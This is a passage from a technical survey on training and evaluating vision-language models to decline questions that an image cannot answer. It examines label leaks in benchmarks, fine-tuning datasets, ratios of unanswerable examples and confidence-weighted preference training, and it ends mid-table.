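Zhu and colleagues also degraded 250 of the images and repeated the questions with five models. Adding random noise generally made the models decline to answer less often, even though it left less usable information in the images. The researchers suggest that traces of recognisable content gave the models false confidence, but they did not test this explanation directly.

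### How the label leaks

A model can sometimes predict whether a question is answerable without comparing it with the image. If every unanswerable table has a blank cell and no answerable table does, spotting the blank is enough. He and Chen measured such leaks with *probes*, small classifiers trained on another model's internal state. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B either the question without its image or the image without its question, and recorded the model's internal state just before it would have begun to reply. They then trained a two-layer network to predict from that state whether the question was answerable, and tested the network on held-out items. In multiple-choice tests, the question-only input included the answer options.

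The question-only probe was right on 90.17% of MM-UPD, and the image-only probe was right on 99.67% of TUBench's tables. The next table gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of the success rates on answerable and unanswerable items, so chance is always 50%.

| Test | Question only | Image only |
|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| MM-UPD, right option removed | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| MM-UPD, unrelated options | 98.1% | 50.0% |
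| MM-UPD, wrong image | 50.0% | 74.7% |
| TUBench, code | 55.4% | 59.7% |
| TUBench, photographs | 77.9% | 50.1% |
| TUBench, geometry | 77.2% | 50.0% |
| TUBench, tables | 50.0% | 99.7% |
| VAD-R | 48.2% | 47.6% |

The clue that a question is unanswerable is usually in the part the builder edited. TUBench's table questions appear once with an intact table and once with a blanked one, so only the image distinguishes the two versions. For geometry, the diagram stays the same and the question is shortened, so the clue is in the text.

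MM-UPD's overall question-only score of 90.17% comes from the answer options. In the unrelated-options setting, the whole task is to notice that the options don't fit the question, as when a question about strawberries is paired with bicycles. A high question-only score there suggests that the setting doesn't test vision, rather than that it leaks the answer. When the correct option is removed instead, finding out that "baby carrots" is missing from the list should require looking at the refrigerator, yet the probe scored almost perfectly without the image.

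The subject of a TUBench question about a photograph often suggests whether the question can be answered. A photograph often shows whether a room has at least two windows, but it usually doesn't show whether a television is larger than 15 inches. Someone who knows this about photographs in general could guess well without seeing the pictures, and a model can use the same knowledge to score well without checking the photograph it is given.

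Question-only accuracy on UNK-VQA stays near chance, probably because its answerable items went through the same edits as its unanswerable ones. Workers assigned the labels after the edits, so a black mask can appear in either group. He and Chen report a question-only accuracy of 61.46% on the masked images, but labelling every item unanswerable would give the same score, because 61.46% of them are unanswerable. The balanced accuracy is 49.4%.

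A model doesn't necessarily use a leak that a trained probe can find. He and colleagues had foreseen the problem with blank cells and tested for it by blanking cells that didn't matter to the question in 168 tables. The models did about as well on these as on the intact tables, so they weren't treating every blank as a reason to decline. This is compatible with the probe's result, because the probe learned what a blank meant from labelled examples that the models didn't have. The danger is greatest when developers train on such a set, because the model can then learn to decline whenever a cell is blank. Putting harmless blanks into the answerable tables would remove the clue.

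He and Chen did not probe MM-AQA. It uses masks, blurs and hidden pages to turn answerable items into unanswerable ones, and an image-only probe could probably detect these edits too.

### Filtering out the clues

He and Chen built VAD-R to avoid such clues. It uses unedited photographs from DOCCI, a collection with detailed descriptions, and asks questions that can't be answered for ordinary reasons. One asks for the number on a blue billboard that is too far away and out of focus to read. Small or low-resolution details account for 52% of the unanswerable questions and hidden details for 44%, with some questions in both groups. The object is absent altogether in fewer than 10%, so VAD-R mostly tests missing detail rather than false premises.

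The construction had three stages:

1. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B wrote questions of both kinds, each with a rationale. An initial quality check left 30,386.
2. A question-only probe tried to predict each label. He and Chen kept roughly the third that it predicted worst within each category, which left 8,357 questions, 4,066 of them unanswerable.
3. Qwen3.6-27B checked the 4,066 unanswerable questions against their images, and 926 passed. He and Chen added 926 answerable ones, for a total of 1,852.

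The test set contains 300 held-out questions. A human expert checked 100 of them and found 93 labels correct, 6 wrong and 1 borderline.

The second stage weakens the evidence that VAD-R doesn't leak. It discards the questions whose labels a question-only probe predicts well, and the leak test then applies the same kind of probe, on the same Qwen model, to the remaining questions. This filtering makes a result near chance likely, but clues that the model misses could remain. Testing a different language model, or people who see only the questions, would be a more independent check. The final probe also had only 300 questions to train on, which is probably enough to detect a clue as obvious as a blank cell, but perhaps not a faint pattern in the wording. The image-only result is better evidence because He and Chen did not filter on it.

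The same stage may also select mislabelled questions. If the generator labels an answerable question unanswerable, the wording will often look answerable, so the probe's prediction will differ from the label and the filter will keep the question. This may partly explain why only 23% of the unanswerable candidates passed the final check. Mislabelled questions in the answerable half could survive in the same way, and He and Chen describe no equivalent final check for that half.

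Another weakness is that nearly every step used Qwen models. They wrote the questions, supplied the probe, checked the images and judged the replies, and four of the eleven models tested on the set are also Qwen models. If all the Qwen models fail to read a small sign that a person, or a model with a better vision encoder, could read, the generator would label the sign unreadable, the checker would accept the label, and a model that read the sign correctly would lose a point. The DOCCI descriptions and the human audit offer some protection, but the audit covered only 100 questions.

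### Offering an "unanswerable" option

In many tests, the prompt makes clear that the model may decline to answer. Guo and colleagues asked outright whether each question was answerable, or listed "unanswerable" among the choices. This makes scoring simple, since nobody has to decide whether a free-form reply amounts to a refusal. But it doesn't test whether the model would decline without that cue, which is missing in ordinary use, when someone asks about a birthday cake without mentioning that the image may not show one.

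Madhusudhan and colleagues measured the effect in MM-AQA by asking the same questions with different instructions. On the documents, adding a warning about consequences for wrong answers raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's abstention recall from 17.0% to 71.2% and GPT-5's from 2.0% to 53.5%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than three points for both. On VAD-R, He and Chen found a similar gap between direct answering and explicit judgment. A high score on a test that offers the option to abstain shows that a model can recognise missing evidence when prompted, but it is poor evidence that the model will mention the problem unprompted.

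A hint in the prompt can reveal that a question is unanswerable if only unanswerable questions carry it. In one UNK-VQA experiment, Guo and colleagues added a hint to the unanswerable questions. It gave the model a possible reason for declining and permission to reply "unanswerable". With one worked example in the prompt, the accuracy of a model called Otter rose from 10.54% to 59.59%. They took the gain as a sign that the explanation helped the model understand the question, but the hint may also have given away the answer.

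When a model chooses "unanswerable", we also can't tell whether it noticed that the yogurt label is turned away or believes that there is no yogurt. It is still useful to test whether the model can judge if a question is answerable, as well as how it responds when asked the question directly. Comparing the two results helps to distinguish a model that doesn't recognise that evidence is missing from one that does but answers anyway.

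### Leaving out answerable questions

MoHoBench contains no answerable questions, so a program that always prints "I cannot tell" would have a perfect refusal rate. Zhu and colleagues also score the reasons given for refusing, and a bare refusal gets at most 3 out of 10. But this scoring can't detect a model that also refuses questions that can be answered from the image.

The training experiments support only limited conclusions. The training data paired honest replies written by GPT-4o and o1 with dishonest replies from the models under test, and included an equal amount of general preference data to discourage excessive refusal. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate from 28.92% to 98.86%, and direct preference optimization (DPO) raised it to 82.95%. SimPO and ORPO, two preference methods that need no reference model, raised it to 99.62% and 97.50%. SFT raised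 InternVL2.5-8B's rate from 13.10% to 95.68%.

The only reported check on general ability is MMMU, where Qwen's accuracy fell from 50.85% to 49.83% after SFT and to 47.79% after ORPO. The models evidently didn't start declining every question, but a model can still answer MMMU's multiple-choice questions while refusing to count the elephants in an ordinary photograph. Answerable questions about MoHoBench's own images would have been a much better check.

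### A checklist for a sound test

- Give each unanswerable question an answerable counterpart that shares its image or its wording, and make harmless edits to the answerable items as well.
- Have several people check every label against the image, and state whose eyesight and knowledge define "unanswerable".
- Run question-only and image-only probes on the finished set, using a model that took no part in the filtering, and report balanced accuracy.
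- Use different model families, or people, to write, filter and judge.
- Measure direct answering and explicit judgment separately.
- Report the false abstention rate, and list the scores of a model that always answers and one that always declines.
- Break the results down by the reason the evidence is missing, and keep matters of opinion apart from gaps in the picture.

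## Fine-tuning on questions about absent objects and details

The simplest way to teach abstention is to add questions about missing things to the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data, each with a target reply that says what is missing. The shortcuts that spoil tests can also spoil training data, even with this simple method. Projects differ in how they choose the missing things, how they word the replies, and how many ordinary questions they mix in.

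### Negative instructions written from annotations

In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) built LRV-Instruction, an early large dataset of this kind. Open models of the time tended to answer "yes" to any question about an image. The researchers attributed this to training data made up of *positive* instructions, which ask about things the image shows. Their dataset of more than 400,000 instructions also includes *negative* ones, which ask about or assert something untrue of the image.

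GPT-4 wrote the instructions without seeing any pictures. For most of them it worked from Visual Genome, a collection in which each photograph typically comes with about 21 captioned regions. The prompt gave GPT-4 the captions and the coordinates of the regions, then asked for one of two kinds of negative instruction:

- *Nonexistent object manipulation* introduces an object, activity or interaction that is not there.
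- *Existent object manipulation* gives a real object a wrong attribute.

For a third kind, *knowledge manipulation*, GPT-4 altered names, dates or events in a caption. For example, a chart of COVID-19 cases in Japan led to a question about influenza cases in France.

One of the photographs shows a man surfing. Its captions mention a white surfboard mostly out of the water, black swim trunks, long hair, a light blue sky and arms raised for balance. GPT-4 wrote six misleading instructions of each kind and explained what was wrong with each. Each explanation served as the target reply to its instruction. Here are four of the twelve, with the explanations shortened.

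| Kind | Instruction | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent | Could you please zoom in on the red bird sitting on the surfboard? | The annotations mention no bird. |
| Nonexistent | Highlight the second surfer trying to overtake the first one. | The annotations describe only one man. |
| Existent | Did you spot the surfer's pink board riding the wave? | The board is white. |
| Existent | That's a serene morning sky in the background, don't you think? | A light blue sky does not have to mean morning. |

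The pink board contradicts the annotations, so the correction is safe. The correction about the bird is less certain, because annotators don't list everything in a photograph and an unlisted object may still be there. For the morning sky, the right reply is that one can't tell, because the picture may not show the time of day, yet GPT-4's full explanation goes on to call the time "incorrect".

GPT-4 also made the opposite error because it worked without the picture. In one of the positive examples that Liu, Lin and colleagues print, the question is whether a baby elephant is grey or brown, and GPT-4 answered that it could not determine the colour "without visual data". That was true of GPT-4, but a vision-language model trained on this example would learn to decline a question it could probably answer from the photograph.

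Liu, Lin and colleagues filtered out replies that were long or referred to the captions or bounding boxes. Ten annotators then checked a sample of 500 items and judged 91% of the instructions appropriate and 85% of the replies acceptable.

Even so, the data helped the two models that Liu, Lin and colleagues trained, the 7B versions of MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl from 2023. On MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions, MiniGPT-4's accuracy rose from 54% to 68% on the negative questions and from 53% to 58% on the positive ones. mPLUG-Owl's rose from 55% to 78% and from 62% to 69%. A model that had only learned to say "no" more often would have done worse on the positive questions.

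The gain was much smaller for absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture. On POPE, a test that asks whether a named object is in the image, mPLUG-Owl's accuracy rose only from 60% to 65% with such objects, compared with 52% to 86% when the absent objects were picked at random.

### Choosing objects the model would invent

In *Prescribing the Right Remedy*, Hu, Tu and Sang (2024) argued that GPT-4 had chosen the wrong absent objects. Their example is an instruction about a giraffe that GPT-4 wrote for an indoor scene. A model is unlikely to report a giraffe indoors, so training on that instruction teaches it little. Guo and colleagues had a similar worry about irrelevant questions in tests.

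To measure the mismatch, Hu and colleagues compared the objects that MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl most often invented with the absent objects most common in LRV-Instruction, which GPT-4 generated. MiniGPT-4's top 20 shared 40% of its objects with GPT-4's top 20, and mPLUG-Owl's shared 20%. On 2,000 COCO photographs, MiniGPT-4 most often invented clouds and sky, while mPLUG-Owl most often invented people and cars.

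The figures support the objection less strongly than the giraffe example does. GPT-4's most common absent objects include ordinary ones such as men, dogs, trees, cars and tables, although a list of frequencies can't show whether a tree was plausible in a particular room. MiniGPT-4's and mPLUG-Owl's own lists shared only 45% of their top 20 objects, so MiniGPT-4's errors resembled GPT-4's choices almost as closely as they resembled mPLUG-Owl's errors. The case for tailoring the data is stronger for mPLUG-Owl.

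The method that Hu and colleagues propose, DFTG ("diagnose first, then generate"), starts from each model's own mistakes:

1. The model describes an image in detail.
2. GPT-3.5-turbo extracts the objects, attributes and quantities from the description.
3. Grounding DINO, a detector that can search for any named object, looks for each one in the image.
4. An object that the model mentioned and the detector can't find counts as a hallucination. If the detector finds an airplane but no red airplane, "red" counts as one.

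Templates turn the results into training items. For an invented cloud, the question is "Is there a cloud in the image?" and the reply is "No, there is no cloud in the image." The positive items come from objects that the detector did find. Other templates cover attributes, positions and relations. The 2,000 photographs yielded 79,000 items for MiniGPT-4 and 58,000 for mPLUG-Owl.

| Average accuracy on POPE | Before | After LRV-Instruction | After DFTG |
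|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 52.8% | 69.7% | 75.8% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 58.4% | 65.3% | 67.0% |

Hu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of data using 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative items of each kind about the same images. MiniGPT-4 again did better with the targeted set, both on POPE and on AMBER, which also tests attributes and relations. But the two sets differ in wording as well as in their choice of objects. DFTG's template for object existence is nearly identical to POPE's question, while the wording in LRV-Instruction varies, so some of the advantage may come from practice with the test's format. Asking about the targeted objects in LRV-Instruction's wording would have made the comparison cleaner.

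A detector also makes errors. If Grounding DINO misses a small cup, the template produces a confident statement that no cup is present, even though the cup is in plain view. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that data quality depends on the tools. They also suggest repeating the diagnosis after training, since one round may leave some hallucinations or introduce new ones.

Later work has mixed easy and hard cases. To build the preference data described in the next section, Wang and colleagues paired questions with the wrong images and had GPT-4o write and filter questions with false assumptions or missing information.

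### Learning "I don't know" from annotators

LRV-Instruction and DFTG mostly train a model to say that something is absent. They include few questions about details that nobody can make out, such as the flavour of a yogurt. Cha and colleagues collected such questions from VQAv2, where ten people answer each question. Their subset, VQAv2-IDK, has 13,807 questions for training and 6,624 for evaluation.

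The annotators' answers are too short to serve as target replies, so Cha and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 expand them. The prompts contained the question, the ten answers and worked examples of good replies, but not the image. Without the worked examples, the replies tended to read as if they were picked at random from a short list of stock refusals. The resulting training set, IDK-Instructions, has two replies for each question. For a question about what utensil is holding a vegetable, one reply explains that no utensil is holding it and it is just lying on the plate.

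Cha and colleagues repeated these items ten times in the training mix for LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023). The model then indicated uncertainty on 83.67% of VQAv2-IDK questions, compared with 0.38% after the same training without them. Accuracy on ordinary VQAv2 questions fell from 73.6% to 69.5%, but accuracy on OK-VQA, which needs outside knowledge, rose from 62.4% to 73.6%. Of the four categories, questions about absent objects had the lowest score, at 69.72%, partly because the scoring searched for keywords and would have missed the reply about the utensil.

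Cha and colleagues also report that the model kept its performance on POPE. Its accuracy did rise on the hardest setting, from 78.7% to 82.4%, but the share of "yes" replies fell from 59.2% to 39.9%. Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present, so these figures are enough to work out both kinds of error:

| Error on POPE's hardest setting | Without IDK-Instructions | With IDK-Instructions |
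|---|---|---|
| Says an absent object is there | 30.5% | 7.5% |
| Denies an object that is there | 12.1% | 27.7% |

The model invented far fewer objects, but it also overlooked more than twice as many real ones as before. This trade-off isn't visible from accuracy alone, because the drop in invented objects outweighs the rise in overlooked ones.

The labels may have contributed, since a single doubtful annotator could put an answerable question in the set. Cha and colleagues' prompt uses the question about the female bird as a worked example, with "I don't know if the bird is female" as the sample reply. This showed GPT how to overrule a majority of annotators who could see the answer. The keyword "none", which accounts for about half of the matches in the training split, is another likely source of error, because it is a valid answer to a question about what a man is holding when his hands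 are empty.

Cha and colleagues concede that relying on annotators can bias the data. Keeping only the questions that most annotators gave up on would remove many of the bad labels but leave a smaller dataset.

### Questions in matched pairs

Chandu and colleagues took more care to pair every unanswerable question with an answerable one. Their CertainlyUncertain dataset, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, has about 178,000 questions, half of them unanswerable. They divide the reasons for declining to answer into five categories.

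| Category | Why the model should decline | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The answer needs outside information | Who is the pilot of the airplane? |
| Complexity | The task is too hard to do exactly | How many clouds are in the image? |
| Extraneous | Part of the scene is missing | What type of runway did the plane take off from? |
| Temporal | The answer lies in the past or future | Will the airplane encounter turbulence? |
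| Ambiguity | The question has several readings or answers | Which engine is currently working? |

The first three fall under *epistemic* uncertainty, which more information could reduce, and the last two under *aleatoric* uncertainty, which it could not. The division is rough, since someone who could inspect the airplane might find out which engine was running.

The "extraneous" category is closest to this subject and supplies half of the training questions. To make its image pairs, Chandu and colleagues picked out an important object in a photograph, masked it with the segmentation model Grounded-SAM and filled the gap with the inpainting model LaMa. For one part of the data, GPT-4V then wrote a question that could be answered only from the original image. For example, the answer to "What is the spoon made of?" is "Metal" for the original and "I don't know" for the copy with the spoon removed.

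For the other four categories, GPT-4 read a detailed caption from DOCCI and wrote one answerable and one unanswerable question about the same picture. Because the question stays the same in the spoon pair and the image stays the same in the airplane pairs, the model can't decide whether to decline from the question alone or the image alone.

Inpainting may still leave a trace, such as a smooth patch where the spoon was, and the correct response to every image with such a trace is a refusal. Chandu and colleagues tried erasing unimportant objects from the answerable images as well, but performance changed little, so they left those edits out. Faulty edits are a more definite problem. One team member checked about 6,000 test items in this category and found around 1,200 invalid, for example because the object was still visible or the question still had an answer. They report this check only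 for the test items, but if the training items are similar, about a fifth of those in this category have a wrong label.

The fine-tuning results come from Chandu and colleagues' 2024 preprint and cover two models from 2023. The first column of figures gives accuracy on CertainlyUncertain, the second on UNK-VQA and the third on ordinary VQAv2 questions.

| Model | Training data | CertainlyUncertain | UNK-VQA | VQAv2 |
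|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | No further training | 63.87% | 41.32% | 72.96% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | LLaVA's data | 62.61% | 38.01% | 77.26% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | CertainlyUncertain | 78.59% | 60.65% | 69.77% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Both | 79.74% | 59.70% | 77.32% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA's data | 48.61% | 36.57% | 76.94% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CertainlyUncertain | 78.25% | 47.71% | 49.95% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Both | 79.46% | 49.12% | 77.37% |

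Training on CertainlyUncertain alone made the models worse at ordinary question answering. Mixing in LLaVA's ordinary instruction data reversed this loss while keeping the gain from CertainlyUncertain. LLaVA lost much more than Qwen-VL-Chat because Chandu and colleagues used the new data in place of LLaVA's usual instruction tuning, whereas Qwen-VL-Chat had already been instruction-tuned. Half of CertainlyUncertain's questions are answerable, so balancing answers and refusals was evidently not enough to preserve general ability. The ordinary data also has to cover the kinds of question the model should keep answering.

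The improvement on UNK-VQA suggests the models learned more than how to spot LaMa's patches, since that test uses other kinds of edits and changes the questions too. On questions about absent objects from TDIUC, an older VQA dataset, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 47.36% to 98.70% with the mixed data. But Qwen's F1 on AMBER fell from 87.7% to 85.9% with the mixed data, and to 81.3% with CertainlyUncertain alone. Chandu and colleagues suspect their data has too few questions about the attributes and relations of objects that don't exist.

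Fine-tuning Qwen-VL-Chat on LRV-Instruction lowered its accuracy on CertainlyUncertain from 63.87% to 55.86%. Training the model to reject false claims about an image did not make it better at saying when an answer cannot be determined from the image, so a model that has to do both needs training examples of each.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) on the same pairs worked less well than SFT, bringing Qwen to 69.30%, compared with 78.59% for SFT. DPO used the two answers in each pair as the preferred and rejected replies.

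### From one photograph to a matched set

The refrigerator photograph and its annotation can serve to combine these methods. The builder first asks the model to describe the picture. Suppose that it mentions a box of eggs. A person then looks at the photograph to confirm that there are no eggs, because neither the annotation nor a detector is a safe guide to what is absent. Four training items follow:

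| Item | Question | Target reply | Shortcut it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present object | What is on top of the strawberries? | A small bag of baby carrots. | Declining every question |
| Plausible absent object | How many eggs are in the box? | I see no eggs in this refrigerator. | Assuming whatever a refrigerator usually holds |
| Wrong attribute | What does the label on the glass milk bottle say? | The milk is in a carton; I see no glass bottle. | Checking that there is milk and ignoring the rest of the question |
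| Unreadable detail | What flavour is the other small yogurt? | I can see the cup but cannot make out the flavour. | Treating a visible object as proof that every detail is visible |

Training on these four examples alone would create new shortcuts. A model could learn to say there are no eggs whenever it is asked about them, so the set also needs a photograph of a refrigerator that does contain eggs, with the same question and a number as the answer. A question about the flavour of the small Fage yogurt, which is blueberry, keeps the model from declining every question about flavour. Asking what container the milk is in, with "a carton" as the answer, keeps it from correcting every question about milk.

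The replies to the three negative items differ because ending them all in "I don't know" wouldn't train the model to distinguish between eggs that aren't there and a label it can't read.

### How many unanswerable questions to include

Liu, Lin and colleagues varied the ratio of positive to negative instructions and measured accuracy on a yes/no version of their own test set:

| Training data | Accuracy on positive questions | Accuracy on negative questions |
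|---|---|---|
| Only positive | 1.0 | Below 0.1 |
| Two positive to one negative | 0.95 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| One to one | 0.92 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| One positive to two negative | 0.87 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Only negative | 0.10 | Above 0.9 |

They recommend a one-to-one ratio of positive to negative examples. Without positive examples, the model denied nearly everything. Training on MoHoBench carries the same risk because all its questions are unanswerable, and models trained on it refused nearly all of them. *Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?* (2025) guards against this by adding 30,000 answerable questions to its unanswerable ones.

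A short calculation shows why balance helps. Consider the point in a reply at which the model commits itself to answering or declining, and suppose that declining is right for a share $q$ of the training items. A model that ignores both the image and the question can do no better than give declining a probability of $q$ every time. Its average loss at that point is then

$$H(q) = -q \ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

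This is zero if all the items call for declining, 0.33 if 10% do and 0.69 if half do. A model has to use the input to get below that figure, and it can reduce its loss the most when the split is even. The same formula applies within a group of similar questions. If half of all the items are unanswerable but every question about a flavour is, the model can reduce its loss on flavour questions to zero without using the picture. The yogurt example therefore needs to be paired with one where the flavour is readable, whatever the overall ratio.

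An even split between answerable and unanswerable items may also make a model decline too often in use. Suppose a slight blur is three times as common in unanswerable items as in answerable ones. In an evenly split training set, 75% of the blurred items are unanswerable, and a model that has learned this will usually decline when an image is slightly blurred. If only 22% of the whole set is unanswerable, 46% of the blurred items are, and the model will answer more often than it declines. Real questions are seldom evenly split. Even in VizWiz, where the photographers couldn't see their pictures, most annotators judged only about 29% of the questions unanswerable.

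The 22% figure comes from *FinRAG-12B* (2026), which describes a text-only model that answers banking questions from retrieved documents. The paper tested shares of unanswerable examples from 10% to 30%, in steps of two percentage points, and found the best trade-off at 22%. Smaller shares led to more unsupported answers, while larger shares made the model decline questions that the documents answered. This result doesn't contradict the one-to-one ratio from 2023, since the models, tasks and measures differ and the paper tested no share above 30%. But it suggests tuning the ratio on a validation set that resembles real use, with a weight assigned to each kind of error.

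### Refusing or guessing when the evidence is partial

The wording of the target answers can matter as much as their number. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied video questions that fall between answerable and unanswerable. In one clip, a worker scrapes a patch of floor next to some finished flooring. The clip doesn't show what the worker will do next, but the finished flooring is a good clue. Zhang and colleagues call such a question *guessable*, and they want the model to give a guess and say that it is uncertain.

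Qwen3-VL-8B was fine-tuned twice on the same questions with the same settings. In one run the target for guessable questions was a refusal, and in the other it was a hedged guess. The model was then tested with a prompt that allowed it to answer, guess or decline.

| Result | Before training | Refusals as targets | Hedged guesses as targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions declined | 2.7% | 15.7% | 2.1% |
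| Answerable questions answered correctly | 89.3% | 79.9% | 84.4% |
| Guessable questions met with a sound hedged guess | 1.6% | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 86.8% | 99.2% | 87.3% |

Changing only the targets for guessable questions greatly changed how the model treated answerable ones. This may be because refusals on partial evidence teach the model to decline whenever any information is missing, as it is in most videos. Using hedged guesses as targets avoided the extra refusals but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by nearly five points. The model may have begun to hedge unnecessarily, which would lower its accuracy because Zhang and colleagues count only definite answers to those questions as correct.

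With an ordinary prompt that asked only for a brief answer, the untrained model declined 10.6% of the unanswerable questions. Training with refusals raised this to 74.2%, but training with hedged guesses raised it only to 47.4%. When Zhang and colleagues trained on hedged guesses with both kinds of prompt, the rate reached 88.7%, and accuracy on answerable questions under the ordinary prompt fell from 88.6% to 85.9%. A developer who wants a model to decline without being told to should therefore include ordinary prompts in the training data.

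These results come from one model and short videos, and nobody has yet shown that they carry over to still images. If they do, the target answer for the other small yogurt should depend on what else is visible. If the lid shows red fruit, the answer can be "probably strawberry", but if the lid is plain white, the answer should be that the flavour is not visible.

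## Preference training on what a particular model does not know

A model should name the brand of the blueberry yogurt if it can identify the brand, and otherwise decline. Models differ in what they can identify, so a developer has to test a model before creating its training data, and the resulting data fit only that model.

### Labelling questions by sampling

The usual way to test whether a model knows an answer is to ask it the same question several times with *sampling*. The model then picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the replies vary. The share of correct replies serves as the model's confidence. If the correct answer is Fage and three replies out of ten name it, the confidence is 0.3. The method comes from work on text-only models in 2023 and 2024.

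Sampling requires a reference answer and a way to check replies against it. *Detecting Knowledge Boundary of Vision Large Language Models by Sampling-Based Inference* (2025) uses a text model to grade each reply on a scale from wrong to perfectly correct, then averages the grades, so a partly correct reply gets partial credit.

The labels are noisy because ten replies are a small sample. The table shows the chance of each label under two schemes, for questions on which the model's true accuracy is 30% to 90%. One scheme has a single cutoff and calls a question "known" if at least 7 of the 10 replies are correct. The other calls a question "known" at 8 or more, "unknown" at 2 or fewer, and "mixed" in between.

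| True success rate | Single cut: known | Middle band: known | Middle band: mixed | Middle band: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| 50% | 17% | 5% | 89% | 5% |
| 60% | 38% | 17% | 82% | 1% |
| 70% | 65% | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| 80% | 88% | 68% | 32% | 0% |
| 90% | 99% | 93% | 7% | 0% |

With a single cut, a question that the model gets right 60% of the time is labeled known in 38% of cases and unknown in the rest, so two such questions can easily end up with opposite training targets. Drawing 100 replies and cutting at 70 would reduce the 38% to less than 3%, but would take ten times as much compute. The middle band takes less compute and rarely labels a 60% question unknown, although it still can't separate 60% from 50%.

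The choice of threshold also implies how heavily errors should be penalized relative to the reward for correct answers. If a refusal scores zero, a threshold of 0.7 is right when the penalty for an error is 2.3 times the reward for a correct answer.

Drawing more samples doesn't correct for language priors. A model that answers "yes" to every yes/no question scores ten out of ten whenever the correct answer is yes, so sampling labels the question known even if the model didn't use the picture. Guessing can also cause multiple-choice questions to be mislabeled. A model that picks evenly among four options is right 25% of the time, and the middle-band scheme would label such a question mixed 47% of the time.

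### InBoL and its three kinds of question

In December 2024, Wang, Zhu and colleagues applied this labelling to LLaVA-1.5 (2023) in a framework called InBoL. They took questions from VQAv2, ScienceQA and Oven, which asks for the names of things that have Wikipedia entries, and assumed that every question could be answered from its image. On that assumption, a wrong reply reflects a limit of the model's own perception or knowledge. They sorted the questions into known, mixed and unknown using thresholds of 0.8 and 0.2.

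The training data also included unanswerable questions, with a confidence of 0, to cover images that lack the evidence. Some were ordinary questions attached to the wrong image. GPT-4o wrote the others in pairs, one with a false premise and one asking for information that the picture doesn't give. GPT-4o then checked whether each question asked about something not depicted, contained a misleading premise or needed unavailable information. Questions that met none of these conditions were removed, as were questions that LLaVA already declined to answer. GPT-4o also had to explain why each question had no answer, but these explanations went unused because the training targets were stock refusals.

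Each question then supplied one or two preference pairs:

| Label | Example | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | What is on top of the strawberries? (9 of 10 correct) | A bag of baby carrots | A refusal |
| Mixed, pair 1 | What brand is the blueberry yogurt? (3 of 10 correct) | Fage | A wrong brand |
| Mixed, pair 2 | The same question | A refusal | A wrong brand |
| Unknown | The same question, for a model that never names Fage | A refusal | A wrong brand |
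| Unanswerable | What is written on the birthday cake? | A refusal | "Happy Birthday" |

The first training stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 11,000 items, with correct answers as targets for known questions and refusals for unknown and unanswerable ones. It excluded mixed questions. About a quarter of the targets were refusals, which gave the best trust score of the several proportions tested. That share is close to the 22% that worked best for the text-only FinRAG-12B. The second stage used a modified form of direct preference optimization (DPO) on about 24,000 preference pairs.

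The modification weights the two pairs of a mixed question by the model's confidence $k$. Let $s(y)$ be the same log-probability gap as in the DPO loss, and let $y_c$, $y_r$ and $y_i$ be the correct answer, the refusal and the incorrect answer. The loss for one mixed question is

$$\mathcal{L} = -k \log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s(y_c) - s(y_i))\big) - (1-k) \log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s(y_r) - s(y_i))\big)$$

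For the Fage question, $k = 0.3$, so the pair with "Fage" as the preferred answer has a weight of 0.3, and the pair with the refusal as the preferred answer has a weight of 0.7. The loss starts at 0.693, as in ordinary DPO. Suppose training halves the probability of the wrong brand. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.636 if the probability of the refusal doubles and that of "Fage" stays the same, and to 0.649 if the reverse happens. Doubling the refusal's probability therefore lowers the loss slightly more. At $k = 0.7$, doubling the probability of "Fage" would lower it more, by the same amount.

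Neither pair compares "Fage" with the refusal directly. The loss trains the model to prefer each of them to the wrong brand, and the weights affect only how strongly it does so for each. For a known or unknown question, the two pairs are identical, so the weights add up to one and the loss is ordinary DPO.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested the weighting by training LLaVA-1.5-7B with ordinary DPO on different pairs for the mixed questions. The table gives averages for 1,000 questions from the same sources as the training data and for four other benchmarks. Trust scores again range from −100 to 100.

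| Loss and mixed pairs | Same sources: correct | Declined | Trust score | Other benchmarks: correct | Declined | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, refusal over error | 47.5% | 30.2% | 25.2 | 50.3% | 29.5% | 30.1 |
| DPO, correct over error | 51.0% | 26.3% | 28.3 | 55.1% | 18.6% | 28.8 |
| DPO, both | 49.5% | 26.3% | 25.3 | 52.9% | 20.4% | 26.1 |
| Weighted DPO, both | 49.1% | 30.3% | 28.5 | 52.7% | 26.4% | 31.7 |

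On the same pairs, the weighted loss beat ordinary DPO by three to six points, mainly because it turned errors into refusals. On the 1,000 questions, it beat DPO trained on just the "correct over error" pairs by 0.2 points, the equivalent of two errors becoming refusals. For the 13B model, weighting improved the score by about one point on each set.

### What InBoL gained and lost

The full results for LLaVA-1.5-7B show how much the refusals hurt performance. The column headed "SFT, generated only" gives results for a baseline that was trained to decline only the generated unanswerable questions and to give the correct answer to every other question, whether or not the model already knew it.

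| Test | Untrained | SFT, generated only | InBoL's SFT | Weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VizWiz, unanswerable questions declined | 9.0% | not reported | 76.0% | 70.0% |
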